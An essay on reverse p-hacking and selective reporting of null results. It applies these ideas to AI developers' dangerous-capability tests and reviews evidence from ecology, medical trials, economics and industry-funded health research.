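# Reverse p-hacking and the bias toward null results in AI safety reports

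## What a null result means and who gains from one

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually tests whether the model can do dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through work on a pathogen or breaking into computer networks. The results appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. When a test compares people who have the model with people who don't, the reassuring outcome is a null result, which means the difference between the groups does not reach statistical significance, the conventional standard for telling an effect from chance. Most research on bias in science looks for bias toward significant results, because academic researchers have usually had more to gain from them, but an AI developer often gains more from a null result. Reverse p-hacking means adjusting data or analysis until a significant result becomes nonsignificant, and it is one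 of several ways a test can come out null when the danger is real.

### A small invented test

Suppose a developer wants to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they already had. It recruits 40 volunteers with no laboratory training and randomly assigns 20 to use the model and the internet, and 20 to use only the internet. Each volunteer writes a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, and expert graders pass the plans they judge workable and fail the rest. Eight plans from the group with the model pass, and four from the group without it.

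The null hypothesis is that the model makes no difference. If that is true, the same twelve people would have passed whichever group they were assigned to, and the eight-to-four split is due to chance. Random assignment would split twelve passes at least this unevenly, in either direction, 30% of the time, so the p-value is 0.30. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value more generally as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one, if every assumption behind the calculation holds. One easily forgotten assumption is that nobody looked at the p-values before choosing which analysis to present. The paper points out that a p-value can be large because someone selected it for its size.

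Researchers normally call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed this cut-off in 1925 because it corresponds to about two standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, and he acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary (Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth, 2017, *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*). The result of the invented test is well short of significance. With four passes in the internet-only group, the model group would have needed eleven to reach it (p = 0.048).

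A false positive is a significant result when the model in fact makes no difference, and a false negative is a nonsignificant result when it does. The 5% level limits how often false positives occur over many uses of a test, but it doesn't limit false negatives. Their frequency depends on statistical power, the probability that a test gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size is real. If the model truly doubles the pass rate from 20% to 40%, as observed in the sample, the invented test has a power of about 19%, so it would miss the doubling roughly four times in five.

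Even well-planned studies commonly aim for 80% power, which means accepting a 20% chance of missing the effect they planned for, while limiting the chance of a false positive to 5%. Greenland and colleagues note that this biases the comparison toward the null. In basic science, that bias is a defensible way to restrain claims of discovery. In a safety test, it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims there is a danger. A false positive harms the developer, while most of the harm from a false negative falls on the public.

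### Why "not significant" differs from "no effect"

A confidence interval shows how imprecise an estimate from 40 volunteers is. It is the range of effect sizes that a significance test would not reject. The procedure for a 95% interval captures the true effect in 95% of valid uses, but this does not mean that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The observed difference is 20 percentage points, and the standard approximate formula gives a 95% interval from about −8 to +48 points. That range includes both zero uplift and an uplift of 40 points, which would triple the pass rate. An uplift of 20 points still fits the data better than zero or any other value.

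The developer cannot tell from p = 0.30 whether the model is harmless or the test was too insensitive to detect harm. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* treats this ambiguity as the central difficulty with nonsignificant findings. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, goes further and holds that a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it. *Statistical significance and its critics* defends significance testing and blames a bad rule of inference instead. It accepts that reading every nonsignificant result as proof of the null will produce many false negatives, but it favors explaining that fallacy over abandoning the test. On either view, the result in the invented example does not show that the model is safe.

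Repeated null results are also weaker evidence of no effect than one might expect. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies of the same hypothesis, each with p = 0.10. None is significant, but a standard method of combining them gives an overall p-value of 0.01. Five separate findings of "no significant uplift" in a system card could likewise add up to fairly strong evidence of uplift.

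### Four routes to an unwarranted null

P-hacking means adjusting data or analysis until a result becomes statistically significant, for example by dropping an outlier or by ending data collection as soon as p falls below 0.05. *Big little lies*, a catalogue of such techniques, credits De Groot with first describing it, as a problem of multiple testing and selective reporting. Definitions still vary, and Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, describes researchers who run several tests and report the ones with "desirable (usually significant)" results. The word "usually" allows for cases where researchers want a null result.

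Reverse p-hacking is the same kind of adjustment with the opposite aim. Suppose the invented test had come out at eleven passes to four, just significant at p = 0.048. A grader then rechecks one borderline plan from the model group and fails it, which changes the count to ten to four and raises p to 0.096. The developer can now truthfully write that it found no significant uplift.

The terms for this are recent. John Protzko posted a preprint, *Null-hacking, a lurking problem in the open science movement*, in June 2018. As Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) discuss it in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, his concern was with psychologists who repeat other people's experiments and get more attention when the original finding fails to replicate. Seven months after Protzko, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "reverse P-hacking"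 in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*. They studied ecologists, who want their experimental groups to start out alike, and found fewer published significant starting differences than chance alone should produce. *Unlucky Number 13?* (2020) then suggested that the practice might also occur in industry-influenced research on whether products damage health, which is much closer to the position of a company testing its own model.

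*Reverse p-hacking*, Ross's entry in an online glossary of research methods, limits the term to choices made during statistical analysis. Chuard and colleagues also include choices made during data collection. The wider definition is more useful for AI, because much of a developer's freedom lies in elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, time and model version it uses to bring out what a model can do. Under that definition, an evaluator who sees a worrying score and reruns the test with a shorter time limit has reverse p-hacked, even if the statistical analysis stays the same.

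Selective reporting of null results means leaving out significant results without adjusting any. For example, a developer runs its test on six laboratory procedures, finds significant uplift on one, and publishes only the other five, all with correct numbers. Chuard and colleagues, who introduced this concept alongside reverse p-hacking, thought it the simpler explanation of their own data, partly because omitting an unwelcome test is less work than adjusting it. They could not rule out reverse p-hacking, and a reader who sees only the published p-values often cannot either.

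A test can also be too weak to detect an effect. With only three volunteers in each group, the invented test could never reach significance, because p would be 0.10 even if everyone with the model passed and everyone without it failed. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, criticise several large replication projects for counting a replication as a success when both it and the original study were nonsignificant, since sufficiently small samples can virtually always produce that outcome.

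A study can be weak even with a large sample. Bryan and colleagues describe a study of charity appeals in which 11.8% of the people who received letters gave money. A later replication attempt used a mass email, and fewer than 0.002% of recipients gave. If almost nobody responds to any version of a message, the experimenter learns very little about which version works better, however many emails go out. Testing a model without the tools it needs for a task creates much the same problem.

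The remaining route is to over-read an honest null result. The developer runs the 40-person test, reports eight passes against four with p = 0.30, and writes in the summary that the model provides no uplift. This mistake is very common among professional scientists. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (Murphy, Merz and colleagues, 2025) examined 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of psychology articles discussing a nonsignificant finding treated it as the absence of an effect. Only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had missed it. The first estimate is probably somewhat high, since the coders counted soft phrases such as "the groups were similar" and, where an article had several statements, picked the most revealing one. Counting only explicit claims about the wider population still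 gave 54% to 62%. Training offers limited protection. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 surveys with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in every kind of group, including statisticians and people who teach research methods.

Treating a null result as proof of no effect can do serious damage when the question is about harm. Amrhein and colleagues describe a clinical trial that compared the painkiller Vioxx with an older one. Ten thrombotic cardiovascular events occurred among patients on Vioxx and seven among patients on the older drug, with p above 0.2. The investigators concluded that the results "demonstrated no difference" between the drugs. The manufacturer, Merck, later took Vioxx off the market, and by August 2005 it faced more than 4,200 lawsuits.

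These routes need separate remedies. Preregistration, in which researchers publish how they will analyze the data before they see it, makes it harder to quietly regrade a borderline plan or drop a test. It doesn't strengthen a weak test. Bryan and colleagues point out that researchers can make a null result more likely, while appearing rigorous, by preregistering an unnecessarily strict significance criterion or a statistical model with so many control variables that its estimates become unstable.

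### What a developer gains and loses

Policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework differ in detail and change often, but they all set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. A developer that concludes its model falls below the threshold avoids those measures, which may include tightening security around the model, installing filters that also refuse some legitimate requests, restricting access to vetted users, or postponing the release while competitors go ahead.

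The developer usually designs and runs much of the testing, and it decides what the results mean. In the invented test, eleven passes in the model group could mean months of extra work and a smaller market, while eight would let the release go ahead on schedule. That difference can influence people at the company even if none of them dislikes safety.

Developers also have incentives to find and report danger. A developer that reports no danger loses credibility with regulators and customers if outside researchers elicit the capability within a week. If someone uses the model to cause harm, a court may ask why the company relied on a test that was unlikely to find anything, although a documented warning from before the release would also be awkward evidence. Seeming powerful has commercial value too. A company that restricts a model because it is so good at finding software flaws advertises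 it to customers who need that work done.

These pressures are hard to weigh against each other, and the balance probably varies by capability. Skill at cyberattack overlaps with skill at cyberdefence, which customers pay for, so a high score has some commercial appeal. Few paying customers want a model that helps novices with pathogens, so a developer can show general ability on ordinary benchmarks and still prefer a null result on that test. The incentive to find a null result is therefore strongest for the dangerous capabilities with the least commercial value.

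An incentive is not evidence of misconduct. The psychologists' quarrel over null hacking is a good reason for caution, because it shows that people who allege a bias toward the null can have incentives too. Bryan and colleagues were defending a finding from Bryan's own earlier work, that asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raises turnout. A replication with more than 14 times the original sample had found no effect. They objected that it took place before mostly uncompetitive primary elections, and they reported that data from a second replication, also published as a null, did show the effect among people surveyed the day before the vote. They may be right about the data, but they say they are not impartial, and they decline to characterise the motives of most replicators.

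The bias does not require intent. Chuard and colleagues describe ordinary p-hacking as active manipulation that is "not necessarily conscious", and reverse p-hacking can also be unintentional. When eleven people in the model group pass, the evaluation team is alarmed and rechecks the recordings. It finds a plan that a grader scored too generously, or a volunteer who had taken a laboratory course, and corrects the record. When eight people pass, the result looks normal and nobody rechecks it. Each correction is honest and may well improve the individual result, but the team only looks for errors that make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

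## Missing significant results in ecology and economics

Nobody can detect one-sided checking of this kind from a single report. Across hundreds of reports, it can show up as a shortage of significant results, but only if researchers know how many to expect. They usually don't, because the number depends on how many of the tested effects are real. Experiments that randomly assign animals or patients to two groups are an exception. Any difference between the groups before the experiment begins is due to chance, so 5% of tests for such a difference should be significant at the 0.05 level. If the published share is well below 5%, some significant results probably went missing before publication.

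Low statistical power can't explain such a gap, because there is no real difference to miss. A valid test should come out significant about 5% of the time whether the study has 20 subjects or 2,000. (Tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities have no known rate of this kind, which makes the calculation harder to apply to them.)

Researchers have a reason to dislike these significant results. Chuard and colleagues give the example of an experiment on whether testosterone helps male animals mate. In many species females prefer larger males, so if the treated males happened to be larger from the start, a reviewer could attribute their success to size. Body size is then a confounding variable, which the experimenter did not manipulate but which could change how the experiment should be interpreted.

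### The survey of behavioural ecology

Chuard and colleagues preregistered a survey of experiments published in three leading behavioural ecology journals between 1990 and 2018. They examined 1,805 articles and could use 250, which contained 510 tests for prior differences between groups. Only four of the 250 (1.6%) reported a significant difference, compared with the 12.5 expected at a rate of 5%.

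If each of the 250 articles independently has a 5% chance of being significant, the probability that exactly k are significant is C(250, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(250−k), where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k articles out of 250. This gives 0.0033 for k = 4, 0.0010 for k = 3, and less than 0.0003 for k = 0, 1 and 2 combined. The probability of four or fewer significant articles by chance alone is therefore 0.0046, or about once in 220 such surveys, which the paper reports as P = 0.005.

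This calculation understates the shortfall because its expected number of significant articles is too low. Chuard and colleagues counted an article as significant if any of its tests was, but they compared the total with 5%, which is the right rate only for an article with a single test. An article with two independent tests has a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% chance of at least one significant result. The average article had about two tests, and if every article had exactly two independent tests, the expected number would be about 24 instead of 12.5. Tests within one article are often related (heavy animals also tend to be long), so the true expectation lies between those figures. When Chuard and colleagues instead drew one test at random from each article, they usually found only two significant articles, with P below 0.001.

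Chuard and colleagues also looked for signs of how the significant results had disappeared. If many researchers dropped animals from their data one at a time until the difference between the groups was no longer significant, p-values would pile up just above 0.05. They found no pile-up in 427 p-values, from 188 articles, that were stated to at least two decimal places. Fewer values lay between 0.05 and 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15, and values below 0.10 were scarce in general.

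That is only a weak reason to doubt the gradual kind of reverse p-hacking. Chuard and colleagues concede in hindsight that many forms of it would push a p-value well past 0.10, so nobody can say where the adjusted values should end up. Many articles also gave only "NS" or "P > 0.05", and those results had to be left out of the distribution, which partly explains the scarcity of values between 0.05 and 0.10. A researcher with p = 0.07, which readers often call "marginally significant", has some incentive to report it this vaguely.

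They favor selective reporting more because of how easy it is to omit a test. They doubt that whole studies went unpublished instead, because someone who has finished an experiment will usually still try to publish it if the groups differed at the start, although a reviewer might occasionally block one. This is plausible, but the survey has no direct evidence that any author ran a test and then withheld it.

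### Innocent explanations for the shortfall

Up to 371 further articles measured a confounding variable but reported no test on it, though Chuard and colleagues call this count subjective. If those researchers never ran a test, no results are missing. But nine more articles with a significant result would bring the total to 13 out of 259, or 5%. The whole shortfall against the 5% rate would therefore be explained if about one in forty of the 371 ran a test, found a significant difference and left it out. Some of these researchers may have included the confounding variable in the main analysis and seen no need to report a separate test, which is defensible but still removes significant results from the literature.

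Balanced designs are a more serious worry. In a balanced design, the researcher ranks the animals, for example by size, and allocates them in turn so that the groups have nearly the same average. A significant difference in size then becomes very unlikely, even if nobody hides results. The survey was about random assignment, so this matters only if articles balanced their groups without making it clear. If each article had one test, undisclosed balancing in a little under 30% of articles would lower the expected rate of significant differences to 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% interval around the observed 1.6%. With two independent tests per article, it would take more than 60%. The first figure is not absurd for a literature that goes back to 1990.

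The 5% rate itself can also be wrong. Bland (2013), in *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?*, simulated trials in which the groups differed only by chance. In theory, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. They very nearly were for t-tests on normally distributed measurements, but not for skewed measurements, and yes-or-no characteristics in small samples could produce only a few different p-values. For example, if 12 of 40 animals carry a parasite and the animals are split at random into two groups of 20, the exact p-value is 0.08 when nine of the 12 end up in one group and 0.014 when ten do. No p-value between these is possible, so the test comes out significant by chance only 1.4% of the time, rather than 5%. A survey made up mostly of such tests would show a large shortfall of significant results even without any selection. Body size,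 the example in the ecology paper, is a continuous measurement and much less exposed to this problem, but a breakdown of the 250 articles by type of variable would be useful.

None of these explanations clearly accounts for the result alone, but together they could account for a good part of it. The p-value of 0.005 measures only how unlikely a gap at least this large would be if chance alone were at work.

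### Baseline tests in medical trials

Chuard and colleagues asked researchers in other fields to repeat their test. Nobody seems to have repeated it in ecology, but a medical researcher had found the same pattern 25 years earlier. *Methodological quality and bias in randomised controlled trials* (Schulz, 1994) examined reports of 206 trials in obstetrics and gynaecology. Reports of medical trials usually open with a table of baseline characteristics, such as the patients' age and weight on entry, and many add significance tests comparing the groups. Schulz counted 1,076 such tests in 125 reports. About 54 should have been significant by chance, but only 22 (2%) were. Earlier work by Altman and Dore found a rate of 4% in general medical journals.

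Schulz attributed the shortfall to investigators withholding significant differences because they think these make the trial look less credible. He calculated his p-value (below 0.001) as if all 1,076 tests were independent, but they aren't. If one group in a trial has heavier patients, it will probably also have higher blood pressure. This correlation leaves the expected rate at 5% but makes the observed rate vary more. The variance would have to be about five times as large as Schulz assumed before the shortfall lost significance, so correlation alone probably doesn't explain it. The problem with yes-or-no characteristics applies here too, perhaps more than in ecology.

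Schulz also found that in trials that had apparently used simple randomisation, like tossing a coin for each patient, the two groups were nearly equal in size too often, which omission cannot explain. A hundred coin tosses rarely give exactly fifty heads. Some investigators may have used a method that equalises the groups without reporting it, and others may have simply alternated patients between treatments. Schulz also raised the possibility that some investigators "rectified" an imbalance by moving patients or altering data. He could not identify any particular trial as suspect, because some trials will have nearly equal groups by luck.

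Statisticians have long argued that researchers should not run these baseline tests. In a properly randomised trial, every baseline difference is known to be due to chance, and Schulz quotes Altman's description of testing for it as "clearly absurd". *Prevalence and implications of significance testing for baseline covariate imbalance*, a study of cancer trials, adds that chance differences do not prevent valid conclusions, because the standard analysis allows for them. *The Enduring Table 1 Fallacy* found that the practice was still common in trials across 101 anaesthesiology and pain journals, with no decline over time. On this view, when an investigator hides a significant baseline test, the difference it detected is usually harmless.

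If researchers habitually leave out significant baseline tests, they'll occasionally leave out one that shows a real problem with a trial. In *Baseline testing in cluster randomised controlled trials*, Bolzern, Mitchell and Torgerson (2019) reanalysed a trial that had randomised whole groups of people and recruited the individuals afterwards, when recruiters could know which treatment each group would get. Five of ten baseline characteristics differed with p below 0.0001, which showed that random assignment had failed to produce comparable patients.

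Investigators of research fraud use the same even distribution of p-values as a benchmark, which has limits. *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values* criticises an analysis of 33 trials by one research group, whose leader later admitted fraud. It accepts the finding of fraud but objects that the analysis dismissed the correlation between baseline characteristics. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* replaces the theoretical benchmark with the distribution that other researchers had found in a large set of authentic trials. This helps with correlation and rounding, but it would be a poor way to detect selective reporting, because if most honest trials leave out an occasional embarrassing baseline comparison, the benchmark already reflects those omissions.

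### Sniff tests in economics

*Sniff Tests in Economics* (Snyder and Zhuo, 2018) presented a version of the same idea four months before the ecologists published theirs. A sniff test is an auxiliary test of whether a main result is credible. For example, a researcher might test whether the treatment and control groups were similar at baseline, or whether two regions were already on different economic paths before a policy reached one of them. Snyder and Zhuo chose the name because a significant result is bad news for the author and the standards for passing are informal.

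The later version, *Examining Selection Pressures in the Publication Process* (Snyder and Zhuo, 2023), covers 29,776 sniff tests from 893 articles published from 2005 to 2015 in 59 economics journals. It handles balanced designs better than the ecology survey. It separates out the randomised trials in which researchers probably could not have improved the balance between groups, for instance because a public lottery decided who got the treatment. It also weights every table of results equally, so that an article with a very long table does not dominate. The other tests in the comparison below either come from studies without random assignment or check something other than balance in a trial. They exclude studies that matched similar subjects to each other.

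| Range of p-values | Expected by chance | Balance tests in trials | Other sniff tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 5% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 5% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 5% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

In the balance tests, unlike in ecology, the clear shortfall is in p-values between 0.05 and 0.15. Almost nothing is missing below 0.05, where 4.6% of the p-values fall. Snyder and Zhuo describe this as significantly below the expected 5%, but the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so it isn't, and their own table does not mark it as significant. Economists often treat p < 0.10 as significant too, which could explain the missing values up to 0.10 but not those above it. It would also be odd for authors or journals to remove a p-value of 0.12 more readily than one of 0.02. Perhaps a few trials had faulty randomisation and produced enough very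 small p-values to refill the lowest range, but Snyder and Zhuo assume that such faults are rare.

Snyder and Zhuo use the shortfall of p-values below 0.15 to estimate how many results the publication process removed. Of every 100 balance tests, 15 should have p-values below 0.15, but just over 10% of published tests do. If researchers raised the missing p-values by adjusting the data or analysis, all 100 tests are still in print, and between four and five of the 15 have moved above 0.15, or 31%. If authors or journals deleted the missing tests instead, the 85 tests above 0.15 make up just under 90% of about 95 published tests. That leaves about ten below 0.15, so about five of the 15 are gone, or 34%. Because the two estimates are close, the removal rate is fairly well determined if the assumptions hold, but it remains unclear whether the cause is reverse p-hacking or selective reporting.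 A method that Andrews and Kasy developed for main results gives broadly similar estimates for two individual journals, although it puts removal at 17% for the *American Economic Review*, where Snyder and Zhuo's range is 28% to 31%.

One comparison in the paper does not fit the removal explanation very well. Significant results should be rarer still in trials where researchers could have repeated the random draw until the groups looked alike, or definitely used some method to improve balance. Instead, the p-values from these trials closely followed the even distribution. Snyder and Zhuo interpret this as a sign of little additional removal in that group. It is hard to see why researchers with more control over the balance of their groups would have fewer missing results. The estimate of one third also depends on only 85 articles.

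Studies that match similar subjects show how legitimate adjustment changes p-values. Before matching, p-values cluster heavily below 0.10. After matching, few are below 0.50 and there is a spike above 0.90. Making groups more alike can therefore raise p-values far past 0.05, which supports the ecologists' later doubts that p-values would cluster just above that threshold.

The other sniff tests show an excess of small p-values. These studies did not assign treatment at random, and their research design may be flawed, so a significant sniff test often reflects a real problem. Snyder and Zhuo estimate that at least 14% of the p-values below 0.15 reflected real flaws, or at least 40% if authors and journals removed these tests at the same rate as balance tests. Removing them therefore does more harm than removing balance tests from randomised trials. When one of these tests had a p-value below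 0.15, authors still treated the result as a pass or attributed it to chance in 52% of cases. The figure was 78% for balance tests in randomised trials, where that interpretation was much better justified.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test in economics repeats the main analysis where the effect should be absent. If a new law appears to raise wages, an economist might run the same analysis on a period before the law existed. A significant effect in that period suggests that something other than the law is responsible for the original result. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang collected placebo tests from 377 papers published in 11 journals between 2009 and 2021 (*Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, 2023). They piloted the method on a twelfth journal, and a research assistant withheld the list of papers from them until they had posted their analysis plan.

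They included only tests where the economists expected no effect and took a null result as support for their design. They counted each paper as one observation so that related tests within a paper weren't treated as independent. On average, 3.1% of a paper's placebo tests were significant, against the expected 5% (p = 0.00009). Their main prediction concerned significant placebo effects in the same direction as the main finding, which are the most embarrassing kind. Chance should produce these in 2.5% of tests, but they found 1.29%. Some of the placebo effects were probably real, so the expected rate was, if anything, higher than 2.5%.

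If economists were removing embarrassing results, effects in the opposite direction should have survived more often. Their rate was higher, at 1.82% compared with 1.29%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). The test was also fairly weak. Its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it had an 80% chance of detecting, was 1.2 percentage points, more than twice the observed difference. The comparison therefore neither confirms nor undermines the idea that authors remove results according to how embarrassing they are.

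Dreber and colleagues kept five hard-to-classify papers in their main analysis. Excluding these papers lowers the overall rate from 3.1% to 2.4%, which makes the shortfall larger. The researchers had not preregistered this exclusion, and they acknowledge that they had some freedom in their coding decisions.

Dreber and colleagues' 3.1% is lower than the 9.1% for Snyder and Zhuo's other sniff tests, a category that includes placebo tests, probably mostly because the two teams counted different kinds of tests. Snyder and Zhuo included many checks that often detect real flaws, while Dreber and colleagues kept only tests where the economists said they expected no effect. That rule is sensible, but it could also create part of the shortfall. An economist whose placebo test comes out significant may rewrite the paper so that it no longer says the test should show no effect, which removes the test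 from the sample. Dreber and colleagues also cannot tell whether authors left out significant tests or journals rejected the papers that contained them.

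## Industry-funded studies of harm

Unlike an ecologist who leaves out an awkward baseline test to protect a paper, a company that pays for research on whether its own product is dangerous has the product to protect. *Industry influence on mental health research* describes a common bias in favor of the sponsor's products, known as the funding effect.

Studies of harm have no known expected rate of significant results, unlike the 5% for baseline tests, so researchers compare industry-funded studies with independent ones. The independent studies are an imperfect benchmark because they may address different questions and their researchers may hope to find harm.

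### Second-hand smoke, bisphenol A and mobile phones

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who wrote it or what hypothesis Barnes and Bero were testing. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that second-hand smoke is not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry affiliations wrote 29 of them. After controlling for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of reaching this conclusion were 88.4 times as high for reviews by industry-affiliated authors as for other reviews (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

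The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and it is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that a review by industry-affiliated authors was 88 times more likely to find no harm, but 88 is an odds ratio. The same news item puts the share of affiliated reviews that found no harm at 94%, or 29 of 31. Of the other 75 reviews, 10 (13%) found no harm, so the affiliated reviews were about seven times as likely to do so.

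Reviewers working in the same years had mostly the same studies available, so most of the gap must come from which studies they chose and how they interpreted them. Money need not have changed anyone's mind, because a tobacco company that wants a reassuring review can hire a scientist who already doubts the harm. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry's main aim was to generate controversy about the risks, and paying for supportive research was one of its strategies.

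Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans. The chemical mimics the hormone estrogen, and scientists disagree about whether low doses are harmful. *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2005) counted 115 animal studies, 94 of which reported significant effects. In 31 publications, the effects appeared below the dose that US regulators treated as safe. More than 90% of government-funded studies found effects, while no industry-funded study did. The American Plastics Council had funded a report that called the evidence weak after reviewing only 19 studies.

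Seven months later the number of studies had reached 130. *Large effects from small exposures* (vom Saal and Welshons, 2006) reports effects in 109 of the 119 government-funded studies and in none of the 11 funded by industry. If funding made no difference, the probability that all 11 industry studies would be among the 21 without effects would be about one in eight billion, so chance is not a serious explanation.

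However, the industry count of zero may depend on how the two authors classified studies. Their own list of studies with effects includes a rat experiment by Elswick and colleagues, in which prostate weight differed significantly at three of five doses, and they later name Elswick's study among those that industry funded. That is consistent with a count of zero only if they classified the study by its authors' conclusions rather than its data. The government-funded total is also odd. If bisphenol A had a real effect in all 119 experiments and each had 80% power, about 95 would have found it, instead of 109. Measuring several outcomes gives a study more chances of a significant result, which would raise the number, but the ordinary preference for positive findings probably raised it too. Vom Saal was also counting confirmations of his own work, since his laboratory's low-dose findings had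 started the controversy.

*Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 59 experiments that exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation mobile phones emit. The experimenters measured brain activity, hormone levels, heart function, mental performance or symptoms. Four of the 12 studies funded only by industry reported at least one significant effect, compared with nine of the 11 funded by public agencies or charities. The odds ratio was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.78.

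| Research | No harm or effect found, industry | No harm or effect found, independent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of second-hand smoke (Barnes and Bero) | 29 of 31 (94%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |
| Animal studies of bisphenol A (vom Saal and Welshons) | 11 of 11 (100%) | 10 of 119 (8%) |
| Experiments on phone radiation (Huss and colleagues) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

The phone result is the most fragile of the three. An exact test comparing four of 12 with nine of 11 gives p = 0.036, but p would be 0.089 if one more industry study had reported an effect.

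It's also unclear which group of phone studies is biased, because somewhat fewer industry studies reported a significant result than chance alone would produce, and more publicly funded studies did. The industry studies reported a median of 17.5 outcomes each. If phones had no effect and the outcomes were independent, a study of that size would have a 59% chance of at least one significant result. About seven of the 12 industry studies should then have reported one, and four did. The publicly funded studies reported a median of ten outcomes, which gives a 40% chance, so four or five of the 11 should have reported a significant result, and nine did. Outcomes within a study are usually related, which lowers both expected counts, and there are too few studies to draw a firm conclusion.

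Huss and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty, noting that public agencies and charities might be more likely to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, who could overestimate the effects. They also left out one study because the company behind it sold devices that shield people from radiation, and such a company profits when phones look dangerous.

### Different questions and mixed funding

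The usual reply to findings like these is that companies and governments fund different kinds of research, and in the phone studies they clearly did. Five of the 12 industry studies measured hormones, which no publicly funded study did. Three publicly funded studies tested mental performance, but no industry study did. The median exposure was 180 minutes in the industry studies and 20 minutes in the public ones. However, only a third of the industry studies placed the antenna next to the ear, compared with almost three quarters of the others.

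Industry studies more often had adequate randomisation but less often kept both volunteers and assessors unaware of who was exposed. Huss and colleagues adjusted for the number of outcomes, the sample size, the design and four aspects of quality, and the odds ratio stayed between 0.04 and 0.14. They had too few studies to adjust for more than one factor at a time, so a combination of differences could still explain part of the gap.

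The 14 studies with both industry and independent funding come closest to showing no funding effect. Ten of them reported a significant result, and they had the highest quality of any group. Their odds ratio relative to publicly funded studies was 0.56, with an interval from 0.08 to 3.80. This is consistent with no funding effect, but also with an effect nearly as strong as that in studies funded by industry alone. An independent co-funder may well protect a study from bias, but a null result from 14 studies is poor evidence that it does.

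Some funding arrangements are meant to prevent sponsors from influencing the results. *Mobile phones and head tumours* describes one for Interphone, a large international project on phones and tumours. Industry associations gave money through the International Union Against Cancer and could see the results no more than seven days before publication. The article also lists several Interphone researchers who received further money from phone companies in their own countries.

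It can be difficult even to establish who funded a study. *Mobile phones and head tumours* states that a Swedish group led by Hardell, whose studies pointed to a tumour risk, had only public grants. Critics later claimed that the Hardell studies had received money from both the telecom industry and pressure groups. In *Reply to Comment on Choi, Y.-J., et al*, the researchers who had relied on those studies accepted that the studies had telecom funding, but pointed out that the conclusions went against the industry's interest. Huss and colleagues found no stated funding source for 22 of the 59 experiments in their review.

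### How a study can miss a harm

Vom Saal and Welshons argue that several studies that found no effect from bisphenol A could not have detected an estrogenic effect. They mainly criticize the use of the CD-SD rat, a common laboratory strain that they describe as barely responsive to any added estrogen, including potent drugs. Some laboratory feed also contains varying amounts of estrogenic substances. Animals that eat it are exposed before the experiment begins, which reduces the difference between the treated group and the controls.

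A positive control can expose both problems. It is a case with a known effect, included to show that the test can detect one. In this research, it would be a group of animals given an estrogenic drug such as diethylstilbestrol. If the drug has no visible effect either, the animals or the procedure is too insensitive, and a null result for bisphenol A is very weak evidence that it is harmless.

An industry-funded rat study that Rochelle Tyl led in 2002 had no positive control. Two other studies had one, but the animals that received it did not differ from the untreated animals. Vom Saal and Welshons think one of these, by Ashby and colleagues, was contaminated throughout, because the untreated animals already had measurements that they associate with maximum estrogen stimulation. An expert panel of the US National Toxicology Program, which tests chemicals for the government, recommended choosing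 animals by their response to positive controls, "not on convenience and familiarity".

Vom Saal and Welshons write that most of the ten government-funded null studies also used the CD-SD rat, or looked for changes in the uterus that bisphenol A doesn't cause. Adjusting for such design choices would probably shrink the funding effect. How to interpret the smaller effect depends on why the sponsors chose the design, which can't be inferred from the study counts. If companies use laboratories where the CD-SD rat happens to be standard, the adjustment removes a confounder. If they chose the rat because it rarely responds, the adjustment hides how the money influenced the result.

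Researchers on the other side reject most of this. Tyl (2009), in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies*, replied that the National Toxicology Program had itself detected estrogenic effects in Sprague-Dawley rats, the broader stock that includes the disputed strain. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* also rejects the charge of insensitive animals, and proposes that the studies found no low-dose effect because there isn't one. Other laboratories had used more mice to repeat vom Saal's experiment on enlarged prostates and could not confirm his finding. His laboratory has since closed its colony of that mouse strain, so nobody can check whether the strain was unusually sensitive or the original finding was an error.

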